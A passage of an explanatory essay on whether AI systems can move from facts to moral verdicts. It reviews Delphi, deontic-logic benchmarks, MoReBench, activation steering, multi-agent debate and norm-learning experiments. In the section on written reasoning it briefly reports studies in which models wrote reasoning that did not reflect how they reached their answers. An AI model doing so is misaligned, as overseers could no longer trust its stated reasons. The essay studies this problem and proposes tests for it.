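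The researchers take this to mean that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But "have the right" can be a moral claim or a report of what the law allows. Someone who says that people in North Korea don't have a certain right may be describing their situation correctly. Some of Delphi's apparent errors may therefore have been descriptions that the researchers scored as moral judgments.

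### Whether Delphi only describes

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive. It predicts what people would judge, and its makers don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for the pattern behind them. They argue that learning from examples reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgment.

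*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system that issues moral verdicts can't be merely descriptive, because calling an act wrong means that people ought not to do it, however the verdict was produced. The paper also points out that Delphi's makers marked some of its answers as approximately correct, including the advice that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are pregnant. If Delphi were only describing opinion, that answer would be correct if people held that opinion, but the makers seem to have judged the advice itself.

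Delphi's designers could have made the same model print "most of our annotators would call this wrong", a descriptive report that a survey could check. So the objection applies to what Delphi printed and how people would understand it, rather than to the calculation behind it. But Delphi printed bare verdicts, and its makers at first billed it as a "moral machine", so Talat and colleagues were right about the system that the public used.

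Delphi's makers also needed norms of their own to decide what counted as a failure. In the test for bias, they assumed that all groups should have all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If Delphi had reproduced an annotator's contempt for homeless people, it would have failed this test even though it had described the annotator's view accurately.

For each example, the researchers asked three annotators and took the majority's answer. Talat and colleagues also object to this kind of averaging. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues say it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because we can check an ox's weight but moral questions have no comparable answer. Many philosophers would disagree, since they think moral questions do have correct answers.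 A better reason for caution is that averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low, but a prejudice that most people share doesn't cancel out. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe.

Some of the data wasn't about morality. Delphi's answers included the medical advice that it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and the religious rule that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. Much of the data came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

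Jiang and colleagues have since tried to correct Delphi using general principles as well as judgments about particular cases, as Rawls later recommended. They trained an improved model on new judgments about questions that the public version had got wrong, which reduced disagreement with the statements of rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that splits a situation such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts. It combines Delphi's verdict on each part with verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. People chose what to correct and which rules to add, so both methods again relied on the researchers' own moral judgment.

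### Assuming a moral framework

Designers could also assume a moral framework and use the data to fill in the details, though *The Specification Trap* objects that this only moves the gap between "is" and "ought" to the choice of framework. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B might be expressing a deep moral commitment or a passing whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the answers, or trying to influence the machine. The machine can use the framework to interpret that choice, but we can't learn from the choice whether the framework is right.

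The paper applies this to assistance games, in which a machine treats a person's utility function as unknown, estimates it by interacting with her, and lets her correct it. The machine can represent uncertainty about which utility function she has, but not the possibility that she has none. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no utility function can represent them fully, however much data the machine collects.

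A moral realist might reply that there are objective moral facts and that enough data about people could lead us to them. The paper answers that we would still need a way to tell those facts from our own biases. A constructivist, who thinks that moral truths are the results of a rational procedure, could give the machine the procedure instead of its results. But constructivists disagree about which procedure to use, and people's behaviour can't settle that either.

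Moving the gap between "is" and "ought" still has some use, because a designer who states the framework lets others object to its moral premise. But the argument does show that more data could never replace that premise.

The paper's own solution has the same difficulty. It attributes the trouble to fixing a machine's values and then optimizing for them, and it recommends machines whose values keep developing through interaction with people. Such a machine might adapt better to new circumstances. But interaction only gives it more facts about what people do and say, and its values could get worse as easily as better.

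Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related conclusion about preferences. People can use the standard theory of rational choice to work out how to get what they prefer, but not whether they ought to prefer it. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Someone who has lived under oppression may have stopped wanting what she could never get, so a machine that satisfied her preferences perfectly would leave her oppressed.

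They therefore want explicit theories of normative reasoning. Logicians already have formal tools for this, such as deontic logic and argumentation frameworks. Argumentation frameworks record which arguments attack which others and calculate which ones survive. One could use these tools to work out consistent sets of conclusions from people's moral judgments, then train a language model on the results. Or one could use them to check a model's reasoning.

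Part of their case rested on tests in which language models reasoned unreliably, but those models are now several generations old. Their better argument is that without such a theory, our only general way to tell whether a machine has reasoned correctly is to compare its answers with fallible human ones. This matters most for questions unlike any people have faced before.

A formal theory can expose a contradiction or a missing step, as the computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument did when it revealed a missing premise, but it can't determine which premises to start from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we must ultimately test these theories against human judgments too. The theories therefore make moral reasoning more orderly, but it still depends on what people already think.

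### The comparison with children

Children learn morality from what people around them do and say. They see people share, hear that hitting is wrong and notice who gets into trouble. Nobody says that children commit the naturalistic fallacy by learning this way, so it may seem unfair to say that a machine does when it learns in the same way.

Kim and colleagues discuss a similar idea and agree that parents successfully teach children by rewarding good behaviour, and that trainers could do the same with machines. But the parents have already decided which behaviour is good, and Kim and colleagues don't think that rewarding it amounts to genuine ethical reasoning. Their objection is about justification. The comparison with children is stronger as evidence that a learner can come to make moral judgments without anyone writing in every rule beforehand. Children plainly do this, so Hume's law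 can't be an obstacle to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to children as much as to machines, so a child who can tell what her mother wants from what her mother does must start with some assumptions. Psychologists disagree about how many of these assumptions are specific to morality. A child also feels pain, wants approval and becomes attached to people, which gives her reasons to care about what she learns. A program that only watched people would have no such reasons unless its designers supplied a substitute.

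Language models are in a better position than such a program, because people often write about each other's aims and mistakes. Novels, advice columns and apologies contain many sentences such as "she meant well, but she went about it badly". A model trained on them can learn how people usually separate values from lapses. The theorem still holds, since text is behaviour too and doesn't prove that people interpret each other correctly. But designers could assume that a machine should interpret people roughly as they interpret each other. That assumption is short to state, and the model may already have learned most of the complicated detail needed to apply it.

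Comparing the machine to a child doesn't justify the values the machine learns, because learning values from other people doesn't justify the child's values either. A girl who grew up among slaveholders could learn their values perfectly and still be wrong. This objection is true, but it is less damaging to value learning in particular because it applies equally to people.

Children can also recover from a bad education in ways that Delphi couldn't, such as by meeting people their parents despised and arguing with them. Talat and colleagues think that this sort of debate is essential to ethics, and that a model built from past verdicts leaves it out. They give the abolition of slavery as an example of a change that needed people to disagree with the accepted view. Delphi couldn't revise its own verdicts, and a user who thought one was wrong had nobody in particular to hold responsible, because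 the verdict wasn't any one annotator's.

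## How language models reason from a described case to a moral verdict

Delphi gave only a verdict. A current language model that reads the boxcar story usually also writes several paragraphs of argument, so researchers can ask whether the argument is good and whether it influenced the verdict.

### From "must" to "may"

The simplest tests check whether a model can tell what follows from a norm. For *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues wrote 640 short problems based on eleven patterns from deontic logic. Each problem gives a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and the model has to say whether a conclusion, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting", follows. The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, all released in 2024.

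GPT-4o got 84% right when it simply answered, and 85% when the researchers told it to reason step by step first. The averages hide large differences between patterns:

| Pattern | Answer only | After solved examples | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must do it, so you may do it | 57% | 82% | 78% |
| You may not do it, so it isn't the case that you must | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| You may not do it, so you must not do it | 72% | 90% | 32% |
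| You must do A, so you must do A or B (expected answer: doesn't follow) | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The first two patterns are logically equivalent, since each means that nothing can be both required and forbidden. A consistent reasoner would therefore accept both or neither. When GPT-4o simply answered, it always accepted the second but rejected the first 43% of the time.

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. From the premise "You must take care of your health", GPT-4o would not conclude that you "can choose to" do so, because "choose" suggests that it is optional. Most people would probably reject this inference too. But "can choose to" was only one of five phrases that Ozeki and colleagues used for permission, so it can't explain all the errors unless they used it far more than the others.

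The last pattern is Ross's paradox. "You must post the letter" seems not to imply "You must post the letter or burn it", but the inference is valid in standard deontic logic, for much the same reason that Prior's first tea argument is valid. The benchmark follows ordinary intuition, so a model that applies standard deontic logic loses marks. The solved examples included the letter case, so the later score of 100% may show only that GPT-4o could copy an answer. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have encouraged superficial pattern matching.

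More worryingly, the models judged arguments partly by whether their content agreed with common sense. GPT-4o got 94% right when the sentences agreed with common sense, 87% when they contained made-up words and 72% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People have the same bias. Phi-4 also shows this pattern in the paper's detailed results, with 88% for sensible content and 76% for the opposite. The paper describes it as an exception, but two columns in the summary seem to have been swapped. The bias matters because we test a bridge premise by working out its implications, including unwelcome ones. A model that can't recognise unwelcome implications won't detect that a principle requires the surgeon to cut up his healthy visitor.

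In problems with two premises, GPT-4o had particular trouble with arguments like this one: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; she isn't a first-year student; so she needn't submit them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because second-year students may have to submit them too. People make the same mistake in ordinary moral arguments, for example when someone says he needn't help because he never promised to.

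Newer models still make elementary errors. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wason's card puzzle with rules such as "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door". To catch a violation, one should check the sunny day and the guard who is leaving. gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B chose correctly, but Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b made the classic human error of picking the two things named in the rule, the sunny day and the guard unlocking the door. The paper presents this example to illustrate mistakes, so it doesn't show how common they are.

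Longer rules are harder for models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gives models legal and policy rules together with the facts of a case. On the hardest numerical problems, the best model got 44.4% right. But these problems test the ability to follow complicated text and calculate as much as the understanding of obligation.

When models give advice in their own words, they use the language of obligation less than people do. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), human advisers used terms like "must", "should" and "have to" about 50 times per 10,000 words, while each of eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times. A model that writes "it might help to apologise" may have reached the same conclusion as a person who writes "you should apologise", so counting only explicit "shoulds" would underestimate how often models draw normative conclusions.

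None of the logic problems requires a model to derive an "ought" from an "is", because the premises already contain a "must" or a "may". To get from the boxcar story to a verdict, a model first has to identify which facts matter.

### Finding the morally relevant facts

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. The move from "is" to "ought" happens in the second, where the fact that a patient refused becomes a reason not to operate.

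Their paper disputes the findings of MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet. Models then discussed the dilemmas, and a language model acting as judge marked which criteria each discussion met. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar think the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list what mattered while the models had to write an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and had the same judge look for the philosophers' points in those checklists.

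| Model | Score for its checklist | Score for its discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that the original scores underestimated the models' knowledge, but weaker evidence about their reasoning, because tiny, outdated models did almost as well as the best ones. Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may really be nearly as good at identifying moral considerations, but an automated judge might also give high scores to a long list of sensible generalities about honesty, autonomy and harm.

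Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Most of the extra points were about how to conduct the analysis, such as framing the dilemma fairly, separating facts from assumptions and admitting uncertainty. The totals were close in the categories for consequences, duties and role obligations, with 1,448 points that only models made and 1,330 that only philosophers made. Zhu and Lazar accept that advice about how to reason may not count as a substantive moral consideration.

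Finally, they argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too fussy, such as those that required an answer to make two points at once. But making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet, and the models used to choose which ones to relax were among those being scored. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test barely distinguished a small model from a much stronger one.

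We also don't know what the philosophers would have scored if they had written essays. Zhu and Lazar point this out, and say that checklists can't establish whether a recommendation fits the analysis before it. They give good reasons not to conclude from MoReBench that models reason badly about morality, but they haven't shown that models reason well, because their method doesn't test the last ability, which produces the verdict.

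Their results also don't address some earlier criticism, because irrelevant details can still affect a model's answer even when it lists every relevant consideration. A 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which they cite, found that irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied how models combine considerations. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B analysed 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time. The top theory often had only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could be enough to replace it.

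In a separate test of six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, step-by-step answers matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when the models could mix moral theories and 53.4% when they had to use one. The second figure averages over all five theories, including one that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people, so the lower score may come from poor theories rather than from using only one. It would also be unsurprising if no single theory fitted human verdicts well, since Thomson's readers were surer about the bystander and the surgeon than about any principle that covered both.

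### Rules and consequences inside the model

A model's explanation may mention rules or consequences that did not affect its answer, so some researchers examine the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Researchers can look for a "direction" in these numbers, a weighted combination of them that goes up or down with some feature of the text. They can also add to the activations along that direction and see whether the output changes.

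*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studied three fairly small models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Shi asked about each scenario in two ways, one mentioning a rule ("Given the social rule that … is this action acceptable?") and the other mentioning outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"). Shi found one direction that tracked the form of the question and another that tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable". In Qwen, the first direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the form of the question and only 0.03 with the right answer, while the second showed the reverse pattern. The other two models gave similar results.

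To intervene, Shi changed the activations h at one layer:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Pushing Qwen along the first direction, towards the outcome form, made it more likely to answer "acceptable" for all four combinations of question form and correct answer. The effect was more than twice that of pushing in a random direction. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.3% to 65.0%.

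Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which the rule and the outcomes supported opposite answers. The push raised the number of correct answers from four to seven on the rule questions and left it at eight on the outcome questions. Shi argues that a general bias towards "acceptable" would have changed answers to both kinds of question. But three changed answers out of ten are very weak evidence, and Shi accepts that the uncertainty is large.

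Other results suggest that the first direction reflects wording more than moral reasoning. On 32 questions with new phrasing, it identified the form correctly 19 times, while a simple search for telltale words was right 24 times. The models don't depend on either direction, since removing both had almost no effect on their judgments. When a question mentioned neither rules nor outcomes, the first direction didn't predict which kind of reasoning the model would use (r = −0.06).

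Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how someone asks a moral question, and says explicitly that this sensitivity does not amount to adopting a moral theory. Elqayam and colleagues proposed that people create a new norm when they judge by consequences and reuse an old one when they judge by duty. Shi's experiment does not show that language models have two such processes.

### Models that argue about the gap

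*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* describes debates about whether free will exists, in which every participant, including the adjudicator, was a copy of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy argued as an empiricist, one as a believer in the supernatural and one as a phenomenologist, who starts from lived experience. For each exchange, the adjudicator scored both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, and the critic won if its average was at least 0.15 higher than the other side's.

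The phenomenologist argued that because we experience free will, we are justified in holding people responsible. The supernaturalist objected that this argument derived an "ought" from an "is". The supernaturalist won by 0.70 to 0.30 because the adjudicator thought the phenomenologist's bridge premise was unjustified.

This kind of objection succeeded in nearly every case, though the paper doesn't give a count. In the three-way debates, the adjudicator sided with the critic in 68% of all exchanges, so its agreement with these objections may partly reflect a general preference for the critic.

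The same adjudicator applied a much looser standard to its own premises. Its instructions were to score ethics by Kantian standards, which nobody had to justify. In one two-way debate, it wrote that the empiricist's reply about brain stimulation "resolves the critique", then ruled against the empiricist anyway because denying free will undermines human autonomy. But whether brain activity determines our choices doesn't depend on whether we would like it to. The adjudicator treated a claim about what is good as a reason to reject a factual claim, which crosses Hume's gap in the opposite direction. Its designers had told it to combine the two scores, so the ruling shows that it followed instructions, and it might still have spotted the problem if someone had asked.

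The adjudicator's reasoning was also unstable. In two debates, it was given almost the same argument about whether moral responsibility requires free will. Scoring only for ethics, it ruled for the defender by 0.8 to 0.3 in one and for the critic by the same scores in the other, with a fluent Kantian explanation each time. The researchers see this as a real tension within Kantian ethics. They may be right, but neither explanation mentioned both sides of the tension, as a judge who understood it would have done.

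Anyone can raise Hume's objection without knowing anything about the case, because it depends only on the conclusion containing an "ought" that the premises lack. The objection is the same for the boxcar, the surgeon and Sue's malaria pills. Reasoning well from the facts is a different skill. It requires seeing that the pills matter because they prevent malaria, dropping the conclusion if they turn out to be sugar, and keeping it if they turn out to be blue. Most people can do this without having heard of Hume, and a model could do it badly even if it could recite his objection perfectly.

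### Whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. It describes a "facsimile problem": nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express.

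The style of a model's explanation is a poor guide to how the model reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies models' explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The highest stages, called "post-conventional", appeal to general principles instead of punishment or social approval. Models consistently write in this style, but the paper suggests that this may be a surface effect of alignment training. It also cites earlier research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, models trained to reason before answering, routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

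Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model writes that the man should flip the switch because five deaths are worse than one. Researchers could do the following:

- Replace that sentence with "the side track leads to a crowded station" and let the model continue. If it still recommends flipping the switch without giving a new reason, the original sentence probably wasn't doing much work.
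- Reword the sentence without changing its meaning. The verdict should stay the same.
- Add something irrelevant to the story, such as a remark that the man is having a bad day. If the verdict changes and the reasoning never mentions the remark, the written reasons are incomplete.
- Ask for the verdict with no reasoning at all. If it is always the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

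No single test would be enough. A model might change its verdict after the first edit simply because it tends to agree with whatever text comes before, even text it would never have written. If a model passed all the tests over many cases, it would be hard to maintain that its reasons had no effect on its verdicts. But the tests would show only where the verdicts came from, not whether the arguments behind them were good.

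*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses a version of the last test, comparing five models' immediate answers with their answers after thinking. The full reasoning was available for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic supplied only summaries or something similar, so outsiders can't see or edit the full reasoning of their models. If newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Lindsey reports, even the full text may leave out steps that affected the answer.

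More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to better moral choices. *ABHBench* (2026) put models in the position of an android facing dilemmas from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Models with extra reasoning didn't consistently score better than versions without it, and they were less certain and less obedient. The scoring system was inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which not everyone would accept as a measure of good conduct. 75% of the models also behaved significantly differently when the same dilemma was presented in multimodal form rather than as text alone. If the morally relevant facts were the same in both versions, something else was affecting these models' choices.

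Some of the newest tests involve little or no reasoning. In October 2026, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 give survey ratings in the role of invented people. Only Opus reasoned before answering, at a low setting, because its reasoning can't be turned off. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether models rank values consistently. For example, a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above comfort should also put honesty above comfort. The study covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off, because its method needs the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, and the researchers couldn't extract those probabilities after a model had reasoned.

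## Whether language models can tell a norm from a habit

A language model that gives a sensible answer about broken promises or runaway boxcars may be repeating something from its training text, which contains many discussions of both. But people who join a new group often can't rely on what they already know. Nobody gives a new employee a complete list of an office's rules, so she has to work out which behaviours are required and which are only habits from what her colleagues do and how they react to one another.

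Suppose a new employee's colleagues all answer messages within the hour, and one of them ends every message with a joke. If she answers late, people stop consulting her, but if she leaves out the joke, nothing happens. The different reactions help her see that answering promptly is a norm and the joke is a habit. She can also learn the norm by seeing colleagues shun someone else for breaking it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey approval or disapproval, and stresses that anyone who sees or hears about a sanction can learn the norm from it. A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number, so bystanders can't learn the norm from it.

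*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies "normative competence", the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. It directly tests whether a machine can learn norms without written rules, because the machine sees only behaviour and the reactions to it. In contrast, the deontic logic problems had a "must" or a "may" in their premises, and participants in the rule-learning experiments were told which acts were violations.

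### Forty-eight invented norms

In the experiment, a small language model, the newcomer, joins two established agents discussing hard multiple-choice questions. The established agents know a norm and always follow it. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." If the message follows it, they share their answers and reasoning, which improves the newcomer's score. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the 50 questions.

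Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms, such as these:

- Include a check mark.
- Write fewer than 30 words.
- End with "(end)".
- Begin with the invented word "zorbax".
- Write "drendal" in place of "and".

The norms are deliberately arbitrary. A model's training data wouldn't include a group that insists on "zorbax", so a model that complies reliably must have learned the norm during the test. The silence about which rule was broken is realistic, since people who shun someone often don't explain why.

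One version of the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough to learn a norm.

This conclusion may be too strong, because the newcomer wasn't told that the group had a norm. It was told to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if the others wouldn't engage, which sounds like advice to keep talking. A person who kept getting "No response." would probably start to wonder what the others were doing differently. Failing to do so is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have found the norm if it had looked.

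The other versions had a "normative module", in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's message before the group sees it. There were four kinds:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit the description.
- Contrastive looks for differences between the established agents' messages and newcomer messages that met with silence.
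- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, and combines these estimates into a description.

The modules helped a great deal. Direct Edit was the best, with an average compliance rate of 61%, although it never has to say what the norm is. The model inside the module also mattered. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano managed about 35%. Compliance varied with the kind of norm as well:

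| What the norm required | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

(Some figures in the paper conflict. For the norm about check marks, the text gives 79% and a table gives 55%.)

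Some of these failures probably come from trouble following a rule rather than finding it. A model might have learned that it must write "drendal" for "and" and still write "and" by mistake. But that can't explain why Qwen3 8B, using Direct Edit, began with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm. The two rules differ only in the nonsense word, so a model that had learned to begin with the made-up word the others begin with should have done about equally well on both.

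### Copying the habits too

The established agents in the next experiment also had personal habits that the group didn't enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent also added stars. The newcomer could tell that stars weren't compulsory if the other agent left them out and the group accepted both. It could also leave out the star itself and see whether it still got an answer.

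The combinations of module and model that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. Many copied habits more often than they followed the norm, though this comparison is a little unfair because there could be several habits and copying any one counted.

Direct Edit unsurprisingly copied habits, since its instructions were to match the patterns in the conversations. The other modules provide better evidence. The instructions for Theory of Mind were to look for what every established agent did and the newcomer didn't. In one run it correctly identified the lightning bolt, but it also wrote that every response "must" contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", all of which were habits. In a run where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module missed the star and described "velmish" as compulsory. Modules that took sanctions into account copied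 habits somewhat less.

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no drawback, because it gets a newcomer in, while experimenting risks silence. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the modules about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer who copied the sonnet might have no room left for the answer.

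Compliance and accuracy both fell steeply for nearly every combination, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, because the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment had the largest drops in this one. They are probably right, but sonnets also make it harder to spot a check mark in a conversation, so part of the drop may come from modules that no longer found the norm at all.

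### Why children copy unnecessary actions

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. For example, if an adult taps a box before opening it, a child may tap it too. One explanation is that the child wrongly thinks the tapping helps to open the box. Wynn and colleagues, citing several studies, instead favour the explanation that the child knows she doesn't fully understand what is going on, and infers that tapping is what one is supposed to do. This would fit the three-year-olds who protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult.

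On this account, over-imitation can be an early sign of normative competence. In an experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers were also selective, copying fewer unnecessary actions when copying left them materially worse off. The language models apparently did not adjust their copying in this way.

Wynn and colleagues say that the models imitate behaviour without inferring whether it is normative. But a module that writes that every response "must" contain a star seems to have inferred a norm, although a false one, as the children did. Its instructions asked it to state a norm, which may be why it wrote one. A closer comparison would test whether the machine enforces the false norm. Researchers could make it one of the established agents, introduce another newcomer that follows the real norm but leaves out the stars, and see whether the machine shuns the newcomer.

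The results also come from fairly weak models. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model by current standards, and no module used one of the strongest available models. Gemma 4 31B complied about twice as often as the smaller models, so the experiment can't support the paper's general claim that current AI systems are unable to recognise what a community enforces.

*SCENE* (2026) provides some evidence that stronger models do better. It tested six models in simulated group chats with unstated norms. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to norms that other members had demonstrated, while Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B showed no reliable sign of doing so. Models corrected themselves about 80% of the time when someone called them out directly, but only 61% when someone mocked them with a parody. However, some of the norms were familiar, such as whether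 to address people formally, and the models followed a norm of informality much more readily than one of formality. Part of what looks like learning may therefore be a habit from training that happens to suit the group.

### Picking a number

A model is less able to tell a norm from a habit if it confuses what people usually do with what would be best. People may confuse the two as well, if Bear and Knobe are right that our idea of "normal" blends the average with the ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar blend in language models.

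They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. The hours averaged about 45. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of glubbing hours. In one version longer hours earned better grades, in another shorter hours did, and in a control version the best grades went to hours near the average. Over a hundred runs of each version, the average picks were:

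- 46.7 when longer was better
- 36.5 when shorter was better
- 45.0 in the control version

When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 gave about 45 in every version. So it could work out what was usual, but its picks moved towards whichever numbers had better grades. Because only the grades changed, this is good evidence that they caused the shift, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 confused what was good with what was usual. Someone shown a list of graded numbers and asked to pick one "based on this" might reasonably think they should pick a good one. Sivaprasad and colleagues got similar results with other wordings, and even an explicit instruction to avoid the bias didn't remove it.

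They also asked GPT-4 about 500 real quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, GPT-4 gave the average, the ideal, and a plain answer to "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" For 444 of these quantities, the answers were usable and the average differed from the ideal. The plain answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

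This result has another possible explanation. A few people who watch television all day pull the average up, so most people watch less than the average. The ideal is probably below the average too. A model that accurately described a typical person would then give a number below the average, on the same side as the ideal, even if the ideal had no influence on it. The same could happen with any quantity that has a few extreme values that are also undesirable. The glubbing hours came from a symmetrical distribution, so that experiment avoids the problem.

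The paper also compares base models with further-trained versions of the same models. The table gives the share of plain answers that fell on the ideal side of the average.

| Model | Base | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The shift was already present in every base model except the smallest, where it wasn't statistically significant. This makes sense, because people write about what they admire and recommend as well as what they do, and a base model learns from all of it. Further training increased the shift in every pair. All these models are now old, and they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

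Mixing the ideal with the average could do harm when someone needs a fact. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4, in the role of a doctor, how many weeks patients with various symptoms would take to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer differed from its own stated average in the direction of the ideal. These answers were usually too short, so a hospital that used them to plan its beds would have too few.

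The model's ideals may also differ from people's, but the evidence Sivaprasad and colleagues give, a correlation of −0.02 between humans and the model, doesn't show this. The correlation compares how far the humans' answers and the model's answers moved from the average towards their respective ideals, and two people with the same ideals could differ in how strongly those ideals influenced them.

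### Predicting what people will do

If further training strengthens the pull towards the ideal, it should make a model worse at predicting people who don't behave ideally. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this on 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its aligned version from the same developer.

The main data were 10,050 decisions by people playing games with several rounds. In one, players took turns proposing how to divide some money. In another, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, however bad the product. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject" with what the person chose. In each pair of models, the one whose probabilities correlated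 more strongly with the human choices won.

| Task | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
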